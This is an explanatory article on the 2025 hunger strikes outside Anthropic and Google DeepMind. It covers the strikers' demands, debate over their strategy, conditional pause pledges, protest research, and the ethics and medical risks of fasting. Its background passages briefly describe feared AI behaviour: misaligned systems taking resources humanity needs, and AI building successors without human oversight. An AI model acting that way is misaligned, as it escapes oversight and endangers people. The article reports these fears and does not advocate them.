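# The September 2025 hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

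## What did the hunger strikers do, and what did they demand?

In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter stopped eating outside the San Francisco office of the AI company Anthropic. Within a week, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind's London office. They wanted the two companies to stop the race to build ever more powerful AI.

Reichstadter fasted for 30 days, Sheremet for 16 and Trazzi for 7. All three men took water, electrolytes and vitamins but no calories. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports on a separate fast, which Elliot Callender began outside Anthropic in November 2026.

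### The companies, the fear and the protest groups

Anthropic makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, makes the Gemini models. Both compete with OpenAI, Meta and a few others to build frontier models, meaning AI at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. The goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and would be far more capable than any person. "AI race" is the usual name for the competition to get there first. Investors had already put a great deal of money into it when the strikes began, including about $13 billion that Anthropic had just raised.

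The argument that AI could kill everyone starts from the fact that nobody has a proven way to make a very capable system pursue exactly what its makers want. A system with slightly wrong goals and far greater ability than ours might take the resources people need to live, and people might be unable to stop it. Morgan (2026), in a profile of Reichstadter for the magazine UnHerd, illustrates this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI, which is told to make as many paperclips as possible and gets rid of humanity in the process. In *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London*, an essay Business Insider based on a conversation with him, Trazzi did not think the models of 2025 could cause a catastrophe by themselves. He feared that AI would automate its own research and build stronger successors without human oversight, which he thought more likely than not to happen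 before 2030.

Reichstadter's worries were broader. He told reporters that people would use advanced models to design biological weapons no matter what safeguards the companies added. He also described a slower route to disaster, in which AI displaces people from governments and other institutions and takes up the resources people depend on.

The heads of both companies had publicly accepted part of this. In May 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sheremet quoted it in his opening statement. Wilkins, in *Anti-AI Activist on Day Three of Hunger Strike Outside Anthropic’s Headquarters*, pointed to scholars who did not share the premise and saw talk of a race to AGI as a way for companies to keep investors and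 scare regulators into submission.

Pause AI and Stop AI are separate protest groups. According to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), Joep Meindertsma founded Pause AI in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023. It seeks a pause in frontier AI development and forbids its members to break the law. Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner met through Pause AI, wanted to use civil disobedience, and launched Stop AI in 2024. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation Pause AI US, told Goldman that she had kicked them out over civil disobedience.

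The groups also differ in their ultimate goals. In *Day 16 hunger strike Guido Reichstader interviewed*, posted on the online forum LessWrong, Reichstadter explained that Pause AI opposes superintelligence until someone can build it safely, while Stop AI holds that nobody should ever build it.

### The three men

Reichstadter was 45. He first came across the dangers of AGI around 2000, while studying mathematics and physics, and later ran a jewellery business in Florida. In April 2022 he fasted outside the office of the mayor of Miami-Dade County to demand that she declare a climate emergency. He told Business Insider, in *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes*, that he fasted for 15 days and felt he could have continued; other reports give two weeks. That June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling.

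His campaign against AI companies began with OpenAI. In February 2025 he took part in Stop AI's blockade of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, and police arrested him for chaining the doors shut. He was still awaiting trial when he began his hunger strike outside Anthropic.

Reichstadter was probably no longer part of Stop AI when he began his hunger strike, although early coverage treated it as a Stop AI action. Wilkins wrote on the third day that he was acting as part of the group, and Business Insider called him its founder. According to Morgan, he left amid internal disputes in August 2025, just before he stopped eating. Stop AI said in an April 2026 post, reported by Goldman, that it had removed him at some point in 2025.

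Trazzi, a 29-year-old Frenchman, studied computer science and AI in Paris and then worked on AI safety at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. Afterwards he produced a podcast on AI safety, made short films and a documentary about AI policy in the United States, and posted short videos on TikTok and YouTube.

Sheremet flew to London from Amsterdam to join him.

Reichstadter told Wilkins, in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*, that nobody had coordinated the two protests in advance. Trazzi presented his fast as support for Reichstadter's, and wrote a few days in that he would not have been outside DeepMind without it.

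### Thirty days in San Francisco

Reports differ on when Reichstadter began. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*, he ate chicken and pasta on the evening of 31 August and set up a folding chair and a sign outside Anthropic's building on Howard Street on 1 September. Morgan also places him there on 1 September. Business Insider reported that he completed a week without food on Sunday 7 September, which would mean he started on 31 August or 1 September, depending on how the days are counted.

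Other reporters' day counts imply that Reichstadter's strike began on 2 September. Tuesday 9 September is the eighth day in SFGATE's *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week*, and 10 September is the ninth in Zhou's (2025) *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco*. Zhou also reports that Reichstadter delivered a letter for Amodei on 2 September, and Reichstadter told two other outlets that he had delivered it on the first day of his strike. The date also fits the holiday calendar, since 1 September was Labor Day.

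Most of the disagreement disappears if he counted completed days. Someone who finishes dinner on 31 August has gone a full day without food by the evening of 1 September, and can write "day 1" on a sign the next morning. So his last meal was on 31 August, and day one was 2 September on the count that best fits the later reports. It is still unclear whether he was already sitting on Howard Street on the holiday.

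His condition in the first two weeks is known mainly from what he told journalists. He said he was "feeling good" after a week. On the eighth day, SFGATE's reporter found him hunched in the seat of a wheeled walker, drinking water that a construction worker from the building had given him. The next day he told Wilkins he was holding up okay.

On Saturday 13 September, Reichstadter spoke to Sheremet by video call while a reporter from The San Francisco Standard listened. He advised Sheremet on vitamins and electrolytes, then told the biblical story of Abraham bargaining with God to spare Sodom if ten righteous people lived there. He wondered aloud whether Anthropic had ten people of integrity.

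He ended the fast on Wednesday 1 October, its 30th day counting from 2 September. The technology and cryptocurrency news site Decrypt reported that he had stopped on the Wednesday after 30 days, and Blockchain.News (2025) dates that report to 4 October. He announced a change of tactics but no concession from Anthropic, and his parting statement accused "corrupt and inept governments" of protecting the companies.

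Eulerpool's *Dramatic Hunger Strike Against Uncontrolled AI Development* (2025), a short item on the strike's 24th day, gives Reichstadter's age as 56. This looks like an error, since Business Insider, the Standard, Zhou and Morgan all give it as 45.

### Eighteen days in London

Trazzi started on Friday 5 September. Business Insider described that Sunday as his third day, and Remmelt (2025) reposted Trazzi's opening statement to LessWrong on the 6th in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*.

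Trazzi stopped his strike on Thursday 11 September, his seventh day, after he nearly fainted twice and two doctors advised him to eat. The Standard's reporter heard about it only on Friday, from Reichstadter, and wrote of a single "fainting episode". The Friday conversation may be why some accounts give a later end date, but the Standard article quotes Trazzi's farewell post and dates it to Thursday.

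The fasting outside DeepMind lasted more than two weeks, but Trazzi fasted for only the first week. Some later reports nevertheless credit him with a "multi-week" hunger strike.

Sheremet seems to have joined after Trazzi began, although The Standard implied that they started together. Trazzi's opening statement mentions only Reichstadter, and Sheremet's begins by explaining that he has joined Trazzi. Decrypt reported that Sheremet stopped on a Monday. Eulerpool's summary of the Decrypt story appeared on 26 September, so the Monday was the 22nd, and his 16-day fast began on Sunday 7 September.

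Accounts differ on whether his health forced him to stop. He had said in his opening statement that he would stay for one to three weeks unless Google acted, so his fast could have ended after sixteen days more or less as planned. He may still have stopped for medical reasons, but the length of the fast isn't evidence of that.

The Verge also mentioned an unnamed fourth person who was livestreaming a hunger strike in India. This was probably Samuel Shadrach, who documented his fast on LessWrong. In *Day 8 hunger strike protest against superintelligent AI*, he linked to his livestream, warned that superintelligent AI might kill everyone by 2030 unless people coordinated a pause, and told a commenter that he did not intend to fast to death. He wanted to reach the wider public as well as people at the AI companies. His reasons had as much to do with the AI safety community as with the companies.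 In *Samuel Shadrach interviewed*, he complained that he had come back to the subject after two years to find AI far more capable and the same people making the same arguments.

### The demands

Reichstadter and Trazzi each published a statement and wrote to a chief executive. Their requests were quite different, although the two statements share whole sentences.

| | Reichstadter, to Anthropic | Trazzi and Sheremet, to Google DeepMind |
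|---|---|---|
| What the company should do about its own models | Stop developing ever more powerful general AI, immediately | State publicly that it will halt frontier development on one condition |
| The condition | None | All the other major AI companies agree to halt too |
| What it should do about the race | Everything in its power to stop it | Everything in its power to stop it |
| If the chief executive refuses | He should meet Reichstadter and explain himself | No request in the opening statements |

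Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop unconditionally, even if its rivals did not. His public statement also called on the company's managers, directors and employees to repair harm that he said its AI was already doing, and to make sure the public understood the danger. By mid-September he was also asking Anthropic to use its resources to end the global race through international negotiations. He did not oppose all AI, and told Business Insider that "great things could be done with very limited systems". He told Zhou that the world's major powers should agree to prohibit advanced AI.

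In his letter to Amodei, which he left with a security guard in the lobby, Reichstadter wrote that if Amodei would not stop, he wanted him to come and explain, face to face, what gave him the right to put other people in danger. He told the Standard that he would continue his fast until Amodei agreed to meet him, and told Wilkins that his goal was "to either stop work, or receive an explanation". He did not say that he would starve until Anthropic shut down its research. A meeting might have ended the fast, but he did not get one during the 30 days.

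Trazzi made two requests in his opening statement, as Remmelt reposted it. The general one, which he took nearly word for word from Reichstadter, was that everyone at DeepMind do all they could to stop the race. "More concretely", he asked Hassabis to promise publicly to halt the development of frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. Sheremet repeated both requests. In his letter to Hassabis, Trazzi focused on the conditional promise and specified that the pause would have to include developers in China as well as the West.

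Such a promise from Hassabis would not have changed anything at DeepMind immediately. Trazzi acknowledged this, telling Business Insider that the demand "isn't about one lab unilaterally halting progress", and that real restraint would become possible if the leaders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all committed. The main dispute about the London strike became whether this demand was shrewd or empty.

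Trazzi's wording of the demand varied slightly. In his opening statement, he asked Hassabis to promise to halt the *development* of frontier models, but in both Business Insider pieces he asked Hassabis to promise not to *release* any more of them. A company could keep the second promise while training stronger models and using them internally, including for AI research, the use Trazzi said he feared most. The statement is the better guide to what he meant, since he wrote it himself and kept quoting it in later exchanges.

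Press reports mixed up the two men's demands. The summary at the top of Business Insider's news story says both demanded that AI companies halt development. It omits Trazzi's condition that other companies pause as well, although he explains it further down. The San Francisco Standard wrote that Trazzi, "like Reichstadter", wanted a halt if other companies paused as well, but Reichstadter set no such condition.

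### What the companies said

Neither Amodei nor Hassabis answered his letter. Anthropic and DeepMind did not immediately reply when Business Insider asked for comment in the first week, and in mid-September the Standard reported that Anthropic had still not responded publicly. Blockchain.News's summary of the report on Reichstadter's last day included no commitment or action by Anthropic.

During the strikes, a DeepMind spokesperson gave The Verge a general statement. It was not a reply to Trazzi's letter and did not include the pledge he wanted, and Hassabis's own remarks about a pause came only later. Still, later accounts that say DeepMind never responded are wrong. Morgan, for instance, writes that neither company responded. Neither answered the letters, but DeepMind did comment to the press.

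Trazzi wrote during the fast that employees of Google and Google DeepMind were among the people who had stopped to offer him support.

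## Could a hunger strike move an AI company?

In the first week of the London strike, Mikhail Samin wrote on LessWrong that he respected the strikers' courage, wished they had not started, and expected them to fail. He thought large movements could achieve a lot through protest, and that a hunger strike could be powerful if it had a just demand, a target who must either give in or look like a villain, a wise strategy, and a group of supporters. He thought these strikes did not meet all those conditions. Trazzi replied at length from outside DeepMind's office, and a long argument followed.

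### Samin's conditions, applied to each strike

When Trazzi said that the criticism fitted Reichstadter's strike better than his own, Samin agreed. His four conditions do separate the two.

Samin wanted the public to see a demand as legitimate before anyone stops eating, because a fast shows how strongly someone feels but not why. Reichstadter's main demand did badly by that standard. People who doubt that AI could kill everyone see no reason for Anthropic to stop its core work, and people who accept the danger can still object that OpenAI and Google would carry on. His fallback, a face-to-face explanation from Amodei, was much easier to support, since someone can approve of Anthropic's research and still think Amodei should meet a man fasting outside. Samin's comment did not discuss that request. The conditional pledge Trazzi asked for was also easier to defend, and he called it reasonable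 given what Hassabis had already said in public about AI safety.

Samin thought the companies would not realistically give in to a small number of outsiders. This is hard to dispute for the demand that Anthropic halt unconditionally, but DeepMind could have granted Trazzi's request with a single public statement. Trazzi denied that he was casting Hassabis as a villain, and Samin replied that a hunger strike is a poor tool for anyone who doesn't want to make its target look like one. Another commenter pointed out that silence from the company could help the strikers, since a chief executive who won't even comment on a hunger strike may look unfeeling; this would help only if the public were paying attention.

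Samin talked to Reichstadter before the fast and was not convinced by his strategy. He thought Reichstadter was fasting mainly because it felt like the proper thing to do, and called this "vibe-protesting". Some of what Reichstadter said in *Day 16 hunger strike Guido Reichstader interviewed* supports that reading, such as his statement that he could not live with himself if he did not do everything in his power. But he also had a precedent in mind, the Birmingham civil rights campaign. By his account, 5,000 schoolchildren went to jail, the country changed its mind, and the Civil Rights Act followed. So he did have a theory of how his fast could bring change, though a thin one, because a protest by one man is far smaller than the jailing of 5,000 children.

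In Samin's account, supporters can help by publicly begging the striker to stop, which gives him a way to end the fast alive when the target has not yielded. Reichstadter started alone. Trazzi had Sheremet beside him and encouragement from passers-by, but still no large movement behind him.

### Trazzi's reply

Samin wrote that American media rarely cover hunger strikes widely. Trazzi answered that he was in Britain, that Business Insider had already published two pieces, and that he had given three interviews in the previous 24 hours. Samin said he would change his mind somewhat if any of the coverage went viral in the United States with a good message.

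Trazzi also rejected the suggestion that the strikers felt powerless. He found it empowering to say openly what he thought DeepMind should do. He argued that even if Reichstadter had acted recklessly, a fair judgement of Reichstadter's strike had to take into account the London strike it inspired.

His answer on strategy was weaker. He wrote that he had thought a lot about why the fast would do more good than harm, and offered to explain in person or remotely, but he did not write out his reasoning. Samin asked what impact he expected and suggested that he post predictions in advance. They agreed to look back at the end of the year. Trazzi (2026) recalled in *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* that he had been "pretty confident" the London strike would be net positive.

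### The empty threat

A different commenter had spoken to Trazzi in person before he started and told him that the game theory did not work. The argument runs as follows:

1. A hunger strike threatens the target with the striker's death unless the target gives in.
2. If the striker isn't willing to die, the threat is empty, and DeepMind should ignore him.
3. If he is willing to die, DeepMind should still ignore him, and his death would make the world worse, because he could contribute more alive.
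4. So DeepMind should ignore him either way.

The commenter did not explain why a company should ignore a striker who really will die, but presumably the reason is that giving in would invite another strike. That reasoning is incomplete, because a company doesn't know what a striker will do, and a death outside its office would hurt its standing with the press, its staff and politicians. If *p* is the company's estimate of the chance of a death, *D* is the damage a death would do to it, and *C* is the harm from conceding, including the encouragement to future strikers, then a company that cares only about its own interests gives in when *p* × *D* is greater than *C*.

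Granting Reichstadter's main demand would have cost Anthropic most of its business, and a hunger strike could not plausibly have put enough pressure on the company to make it do that. A meeting with Amodei would have taken an hour and set an awkward precedent. If a hunger strike could work at all, it should have won him that meeting, but he did not get one during his 30 days. His intentions were also unclear to others, including Samin, who had talked to him but did not know what he would do if Anthropic refused.

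The argument hardly fits the London strike, because the strikers there made no such threat. Sheremet had announced a fast of one to three weeks, which the commenter accepted was "unambiguously not a threat to starve oneself to death". Nobody seemed to expect Trazzi to die either.

A hunger strike can fail to move its target and still influence other people. In 1981, Irish nationalist prisoners staggered the start of their fasts to prolong the pressure on the British government. Waging Nonviolence's *Rules for (hunger-striking) radicals* (2013) recounts that ten of them died and the survivors called off the strike without any concessions. Yet IRA recruitment rose afterwards, and international media became much more supportive of the cause. Those effects depended on the ten deaths and on an established armed movement that people could join.

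### Sincerity, staff and attention

Going without food for weeks is hard to fake, so an observer can reasonably conclude that a hunger striker means what they say about AI. Economists call this a costly signal, and it works even if the striker is not willing to die.

Samin objected that a fast shows only that somebody is very frightened, when the public needs to learn that scientists think AI might kill everyone, and why. Critics on the EA Forum, the effective altruism community's discussion site, were harsher. One argued that AI safety was nowhere near becoming a major public issue, that Anthropic wasn't even the most famous company neglecting it, and that the strike would mostly reach people who already agreed.

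Company employees are a better audience for a signal of sincerity, because many of them know the arguments already. This was central to Trazzi's thinking about why Anthropic made sense as a target. A few hours before his own fast began, he posted a comment under Reichstadter's statement on LessWrong. He granted that protesting against the most reckless company looks more sensible at first, then gave his reasons for preferring Anthropic to OpenAI:

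- Stop AI had already chained people to OpenAI's doors, so OpenAI would probably have removed a striker sooner.
- Many Anthropic employees care about safety, and a man starving at the entrance would start arguments inside the company. Trazzi believed that such employees had been one of the two main pressures on Anthropic over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill of 2024. The other was Amazon, a major investor.
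- Amodei had spoken publicly about AI risk more than most of his rivals, so mistreating the striker would make him look inconsistent.
- Anthropic's leaders were more likely than OpenAI's to agree to a meeting.
- A strike at one company would probably lead to others elsewhere.

Samin called these reasons obvious and superficial, but they are coherent, because shame works best on people who have already accepted the standard they are failing to meet. But shaming in this way punishes a company for having been candid about the danger, and its rivals may learn to say less.

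A commenter who had been sceptical of the London strike viewed it more favourably after reading that Trazzi had talked with sympathetic DeepMind staff. Samin doubted that this meant much. He wrote that some people at DeepMind were already more pessimistic about AI than Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that it will kill everyone, and still worked there. He conceded that the strike might prompt them to raise the subject with colleagues. For the strike to influence DeepMind through its employees, those who sympathised would also have to act inside the company, and in September 2025 Trazzi could report only that some were sympathetic.

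Trazzi also hoped his example would bring in others, according to the commenter who had put the empty-threat argument to him. By then it had brought in Sheremet. One objector replied that several strikers who won't die are no more useful than one, and that strikers who will die are taking a risk Trazzi himself refused. This objection only holds if the strike is a threat. Several people fasting give stronger evidence of sincerity than one, and they give reporters more to write about.

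People disagreed about what kind of press attention helps. One defender thought the strikes could bring the risk of extinction into the Overton window, the range of positions that the public treats as respectable. Another proposed judging a protest by whether it gets attention, whether that attention is generally positive, and whether anybody is lying or breaking the law. Samin thought attention was a very bad thing to aim for, because crackpots get it too. He wanted campaigners to rely instead on arguments that hold up and predictions that come true, which crackpots lack. The commenter who had spoken to Trazzi accepted that the strike had worked as publicity, but worried that it would make the public associate AI protest more with Stop AI.

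Experiments have not settled whether drastic protest repels people. Ozden's research summary, *How effective are protests?*, describes two experiments with opposite results. In one, reading about extreme actions, such as breaking into an animal-testing laboratory, lowered people's support for the protesters' goals. Such actions also get more press coverage, so activists face a trade-off. The other experiment found that disruptive civil disobedience over climate change slightly raised support. Neither experiment closely matches a hunger strike, which is drastic but doesn't damage property or block anyone's way.

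### What a conditional pause would do

An example with four labs shows how Trazzi's conditional pledge works. The payoffs are invented and describe a lab that would like everyone to stop but doesn't want to fall behind.

| Outcome | Value to the lab |
|---|---|
| All four keep racing | 0 |
| All four halt | 2 |
| It halts and the others race | −5 |
| It races and the others halt | 3 |

If each lab simply chooses whether to halt, all four race. A lab does better by racing whether the others race (0 rather than −5) or halt (3 rather than 2). All four therefore get 0, although each would prefer the 2 it would get if they all halted.

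Under conditional pledges, no lab has to stop until all four have pledged, so a lab loses nothing by pledging early. Once three have pledged, the fourth can't continue while the others stop, because they will stop only if it joins them. Its payoff is 2 if it pledges and 0 if it refuses. For a lab with these preferences, pledging is never worse than refusing and is sometimes better.

If each of the four labs promises to halt once the others *agree* to halt, the pledges take effect when the last lab makes its promise. But labs that promise to halt only after the others *have halted* can all wait for each other indefinitely. Trazzi's opening statement used the first wording.

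One commenter, although sceptical of hunger strikes, called this a very smart demand because DeepMind would lose little or nothing by accepting it, since the other companies would not agree, and acceptance would be a publicity victory for people who want a pause. Another liked it because it would push companies to reveal whether they object to halting at all or only to halting alone. An executive who blames competitors for the race should find the pledge easy to make.

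Samin also thought the statement would be easy to make, but he saw that as the problem. He thought it extremely unlikely that every major company would agree unless the US government told them to, so the condition would never be met. In his view, the statement would help only by making DeepMind's position public. He suggested asking the companies to tell the government to stop everyone, themselves included, perhaps on condition that China did the same.

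The example supports both of them. A single pledge stops nothing, and a lab that expects some rival to hold out can make it insincerely. But pledging becomes a bigger commitment as others sign, and the last lab to pledge is deciding whether to stop, so a campaign that starts with one easy pledge could lead to a much harder choice later. Samin's strongest point is about enforcement. If a lab can pledge and then train in secret, it still gets the payoff of 3, and the agreement collapses. A government can inspect and punish labs in a way that rival companies can't.

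Samin's alternative has a similar weakness, since a company's request for regulation doesn't stop anything until a government acts on it. The two demands are also compatible. By mid-September, Reichstadter had moved partway towards Samin's demand by asking Anthropic to work for international negotiations, while Trazzi kept asking for a conditional pledge. In March 2026, Trazzi announced a march to ask Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI whether each would stop if every other major lab "credibly" did the same (*Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, Trazzi 2026).

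### Evidence from other protests

One participant in the thread defended the strikes as practice, arguing that most projects don't quite work but help people discover what does. Samin replied that protest movements have a lot of institutional knowledge that a group can study without anyone going on hunger strike.

Michael Dickens, who had studied the research on protest, thought people were too quick to dismiss hunger strikes. He was about 90% confident that large nonviolent protests are effective, but very uncertain whether this extended to hunger strikes. His figure came from his April 2025 review, *Do Protests Work?*, which looked for evidence that protests change opinion and do not merely happen where opinion is already changing. Researchers can't assign protests to places at random, but rain approximates this by keeping people at home, so they can compare counties where it rained on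 the day of a protest with counties where it stayed dry.

Dickens found five such studies, all American. He left the one on the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests out of his pooled estimate because rain a month before the protests predicted votes nearly as well as rain during them, which suggests that something other than the protests explained the result. Another study found that violent protests in the 1960s backfired by about 5.6 percentage points among white voters. The other three, on the first Earth Day in 1970, the Tea Party protests of 2009 and the Women's March of 2017, gave an average gain of about 1.6 percentage points in votes or public support. To allow for unpublished studies that found no effect, Dickens added an imaginary one for each real study, and the average fell to 0.8.

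He disclosed that he had donated to Pause AI US and would prefer to find that protests work. He also noted that these protests were nationwide and well attended, with aims that cannot have been far outside the Overton window, and that more radical protests might be more likely to backfire. Both points make the results less applicable to three men fasting to halt a whole line of research. The studies also measured votes and opinions. The public does not vote on what Anthropic trains next, so even a real shift in opinion would have to reach the company through politicians, customers or staff.

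The reviews that Ozden summarised came from Social Change Lab, a nonprofit that studies social movements, and drew on more than 60 academic studies. They found shifts of roughly 1 to 6 percentage points in voting and 2 to 10% in public opinion. The organisation's own polling in Britain found no loss of support for climate action after disruptive but nonviolent protests. One reader argued that the number of studies supporting a claim is a poor measure of its strength. He withdrew some of his criticisms after an exchange with Ozden but still found the conclusions overconfident.

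Social Change Lab focused on movements with at least 1,000 active participants and deliberately chose unusually influential ones. It believes that most protest movements achieve little. Ozden compares funding them to venture capital, where a few huge successes make up for many failures. This gives the strikers' defenders some support, since a small chance of a large effect may justify an attempt that takes few resources. But Ozden also lists what makes protests succeed. Large numbers and a unified message seem to matter most to politicians, and protesters do better when the public already agrees with them. The hunger strikers showed commitment, but there were very few of them, and their two demands differed enough that reporters confused them.

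Research on hunger strikes is scarcer. In *Starving for change*, Scanlan, Cooper Stoll and Lumm (2008) collected cases from 1906 to 2004 from the *New York Times*, *The Economist* and the news digest Keesing's. They found that hunger strikes were typically small, brief and "relatively successful" against the state. This is the best evidence against the view that the tactic never works, and the London and San Francisco strikes were both small and brief. But strikes that reach the *New York Times* have already drawn more attention than most, so the sample may overstate how often the tactic works.

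The targets also differed from those of most hunger strikes. Ohio University's *The Atlantic Quotes Scanlan on Guantanamo Bay Hunger Strike* (2013) cites Scanlan's findings that nearly 70% of hunger strikes take place in prison, the vast majority are aimed at governments, and 6% of strikers die. *Achieving justice by starvation*, a University of Bergen thesis, sorted strikes reported in the media into four outcomes: concession, surrender, death and a forced end. It found that political circumstances help predict the outcome. Coalition governments, for example, are more willing to make concessions, but a private company has no coalition partners.

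Prison also changes the bargaining. *Hunger Strikes by Suffragettes and Irish Republicans, 1909-1923*, an Oxford research project, treats each strike as a sequence of moves and reports that either the prisoner or the authorities backed down in the vast majority of cases. The British government was holding the strikers and would have to answer for their deaths, so in 1913 it passed the "Cat and Mouse" Act, which let it release starving prisoners and arrest them again once they had recovered. Anthropic and DeepMind were not holding Reichstadter, Trazzi and Sheremet, who could go home and eat whenever they liked, so the companies could wait.

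## Was it right to risk one's health for this?

Samin doubted that the strikes would work, and he also asked the strikers to stop for their own sake. He wrote that the movement "does not need martyrs" and that they would be far more useful if they ate, slept and could think clearly.

He wrote that he would give his own life for a small chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, and that he had risked an unjust prosecution and years in prison. But he argued that people rarely face such a choice, and that most who believe that giving their life will bring about a better future are wrong. So he thought the bar should be very high and anyone with time to work through the consequences should do so before starting. He also proposed that the AI safety community adopt a norm of assuming that people who decide to sacrifice themselves have probably miscalculated, especially when others who share their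 values disagree about what the sacrifice would achieve.

### Is the arithmetic trivial?

The fullest reply seems to have come from Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong. Pace said he was willing to die to reduce the risk of human extinction by a fairly small percentage, and called the maths "trivial". He added that the moral rule against gambling with lives is mostly about other people's lives. Medical ethics, for example, treats researchers who experiment on themselves as a special case. Dickens had at first endorsed Samin's ethical advice, but then wrote that Pace's comment had made him unsure.

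About 8 billion people are alive, so if one death lowers the chance of extinction by *b*, it saves 8 billion × *b* lives on average. This equals the one life lost when *b* is 1 in 8 billion. For someone who takes a 1% risk of dying, the threshold falls to 1 in 800 billion.

Samin could accept all of this and still object, because the calculation leaves out what the person would have done alive. Let *N* be the 8 billion lives, *q* the chance that the fast kills the striker, and *w* the amount by which the striker's future work would have lowered the risk of extinction. The fast is then worth it only if

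*b* > *q* × (1/*N* + *w*)

Suppose *w* is one in a million. If death is certain, *b* must be slightly more than one in a million, about 8,000 times the original threshold. People who think their death could noticeably change the odds of extinction should expect the same of several decades of their work. If the chance of dying is 1%, *b* only has to be about 1 in 100 million, so a fast with a modest risk is much easier to justify than a planned death.

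It is also unclear whether *b* is positive or negative. For example, a fatal hunger strike might have a 51% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million, and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount by making the whole cause look deranged to the public. The expected gain would then be 160 lives. If the two percentages were swapped, there would be an expected loss of 160 lives. Nobody can forecast the effects of a protest accurately enough to tell those cases apart. Counting future generations doesn't help, since it multiplies the gain and the loss equally.

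The arithmetic is easy, but it settles very little. *Thoughts on hunger strikes*, an essay on the morality of the tactic, recommends suspicion of simple knockdown arguments wherever politics and morals overlap, because people may have chosen the first principles to fit the conclusion. Here the result depends entirely on *b*, and the people choosing its value already feel strongly about the answer.

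### A rule against martyrdom

Another commenter thought the law should leave people free to risk their lives, but he wanted a moral rule against sacrificing oneself that would hold even when one's own calculation favours breaking it. He argued that enough people have martyred themselves uselessly to show that such calculations tend to err towards sacrifice. He also feared that suicidal people would use AI risk to justify dying when they should be getting help, and he expected them to be the only people in real danger from a plan that ends in the planner's death.

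The first point is worth taking seriously for a statistical reason. Suppose a hundred people consider the same slightly harmful sacrifice, and each estimates its effect with some error. The few who go ahead will mostly be those who were far too optimistic. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It supports Samin's advice to give weight to disagreement from people with the same values, since their estimates are evidence too.

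His opponent answered that most people do reason badly about this subject, but could reason better if good institutions gave them some wisdom to rely on. Someone in the thread posted an example that fits this view, from an essay by Michael Nielsen about Thich Quang Duc, the Buddhist monk who burned himself to death in Saigon in 1963 to protest religious persecution. He acted with his community's blessing, after a committee of Buddhists had tried petitions and street fasts. The United States later withdrew its support from the government he was protesting against. But the same essay cites the sociologist Michael Biggs, who counted more than 500 self-immolations in protest over the next four decades, most or all of them apparently inspired in part by his. Nielsen thought many seemed pointless or worse. More than 200 were in India, against a plan to reserve university places for lower castes.

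A rule against planning to die therefore looks sound, and it would have required little change from the 2025 strikers. Sheremet had announced a limit, and Trazzi stopped on medical advice. Reichstadter is harder to judge, because he tied the end of his fast to a meeting that Amodei might never grant. The rule doesn't settle whether someone may accept a week or two of hunger and a small chance of lasting harm, which is closer to what the men in London did.

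### The medical risk

A person who fasts on water, electrolytes and vitamins gets no energy or protein. In the first few days the body uses up its stored carbohydrate and begins to burn mainly fat, though it also breaks down muscle. Futurism's *Defiance AI-o* placed Reichstadter well into this phase, called ketosis, on his ninth day. Blood pressure can drop when the person stands up, so fainting is a danger even in the first week, when Trazzi nearly fainted twice.

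Weakness, dizziness and a slow heartbeat become common in the second and third weeks of a fast. Electrolytes reduce the danger of an abnormal heart rhythm but don't remove it. By about a month, which is how long Reichstadter fasted, serious complications are a real possibility. Lack of vitamin B1 can cause permanent brain damage. Supplements guard against this, but they don't stop the loss of muscle, including heart muscle. After roughly forty days, sight, hearing and consciousness may fail.

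The ten Irish prisoners who died in 1981 survived for 46 to 73 days, Monbiot (2026) wrote in *A Hunger for Justice*, a column about prisoners in Britain held on charges connected with the protest group Palestine Action. He wrote that those who had fasted for 45, 59 and 66 days were far into the "lethal zone", and that another, who had stopped after 58 days, could suffer lifelong effects. Reichstadter stopped about two weeks short of the earliest of the 1981 deaths. That margin isn't safe for everyone, since illness or low body weight can make fasting dangerous sooner.

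Eating again after starvation is also risky, because food can make the body draw phosphate and other minerals out of the blood so fast that the heart or lungs fail. Doctors call this refeeding syndrome, and it can follow fasts much shorter than Reichstadter's. A study of hunger strikes in French prisons found that about 90% of strikers got no help with refeeding.

Hunger strikers outside prison can leave at any time, talk to whomever they like and more freely choose a doctor they trust, according to *Providing health care in politically charged contexts*, a study of a public hunger strike by asylum seekers in Germany. The main ethical guidance for doctors on hunger strikes, the World Medical Association's Declaration of Malta, concentrates on those in detention.

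### Responsibility for people who imitate

One commenter on the EA Forum wrote that Reichstadter's fast felt closer to "delusional self-harm" than to legitimate protest. He expected it to do almost no good, so he judged it by its harms. He thought Reichstadter was hurting himself, and that attention from people who already agreed with him would encourage others to hurt themselves for the same reward. He also suspected that such strikes served to prove loyalty to other radicals in the movement. He downvoted the post and reported it to the moderators because he believed the forum should not give this behaviour visibility.

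Calling Reichstadter's beliefs "delusional" was unfair, because the heads of both companies had signed a statement about the same risk. But the worry that others would imitate him was reasonable, since Trazzi and Sheremet both followed his example within a week.

Trazzi had hoped that others would join him, so he cannot treat Sheremet's fast as an accident. Sheremet came to support him and fasted more than twice as long as he did. Nobody died, but the criticism that Trazzi might draw people into more danger than he accepted for himself is partly right.

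Sheremet was an adult who chose for himself, but that is a weaker defence when strangers may copy a fast they read about online. A striker can't know whether those strangers are healthy or already want to die. Strikers who hope to be copied therefore owe them at least a clear limit, an honest account of the danger and visible medical help.

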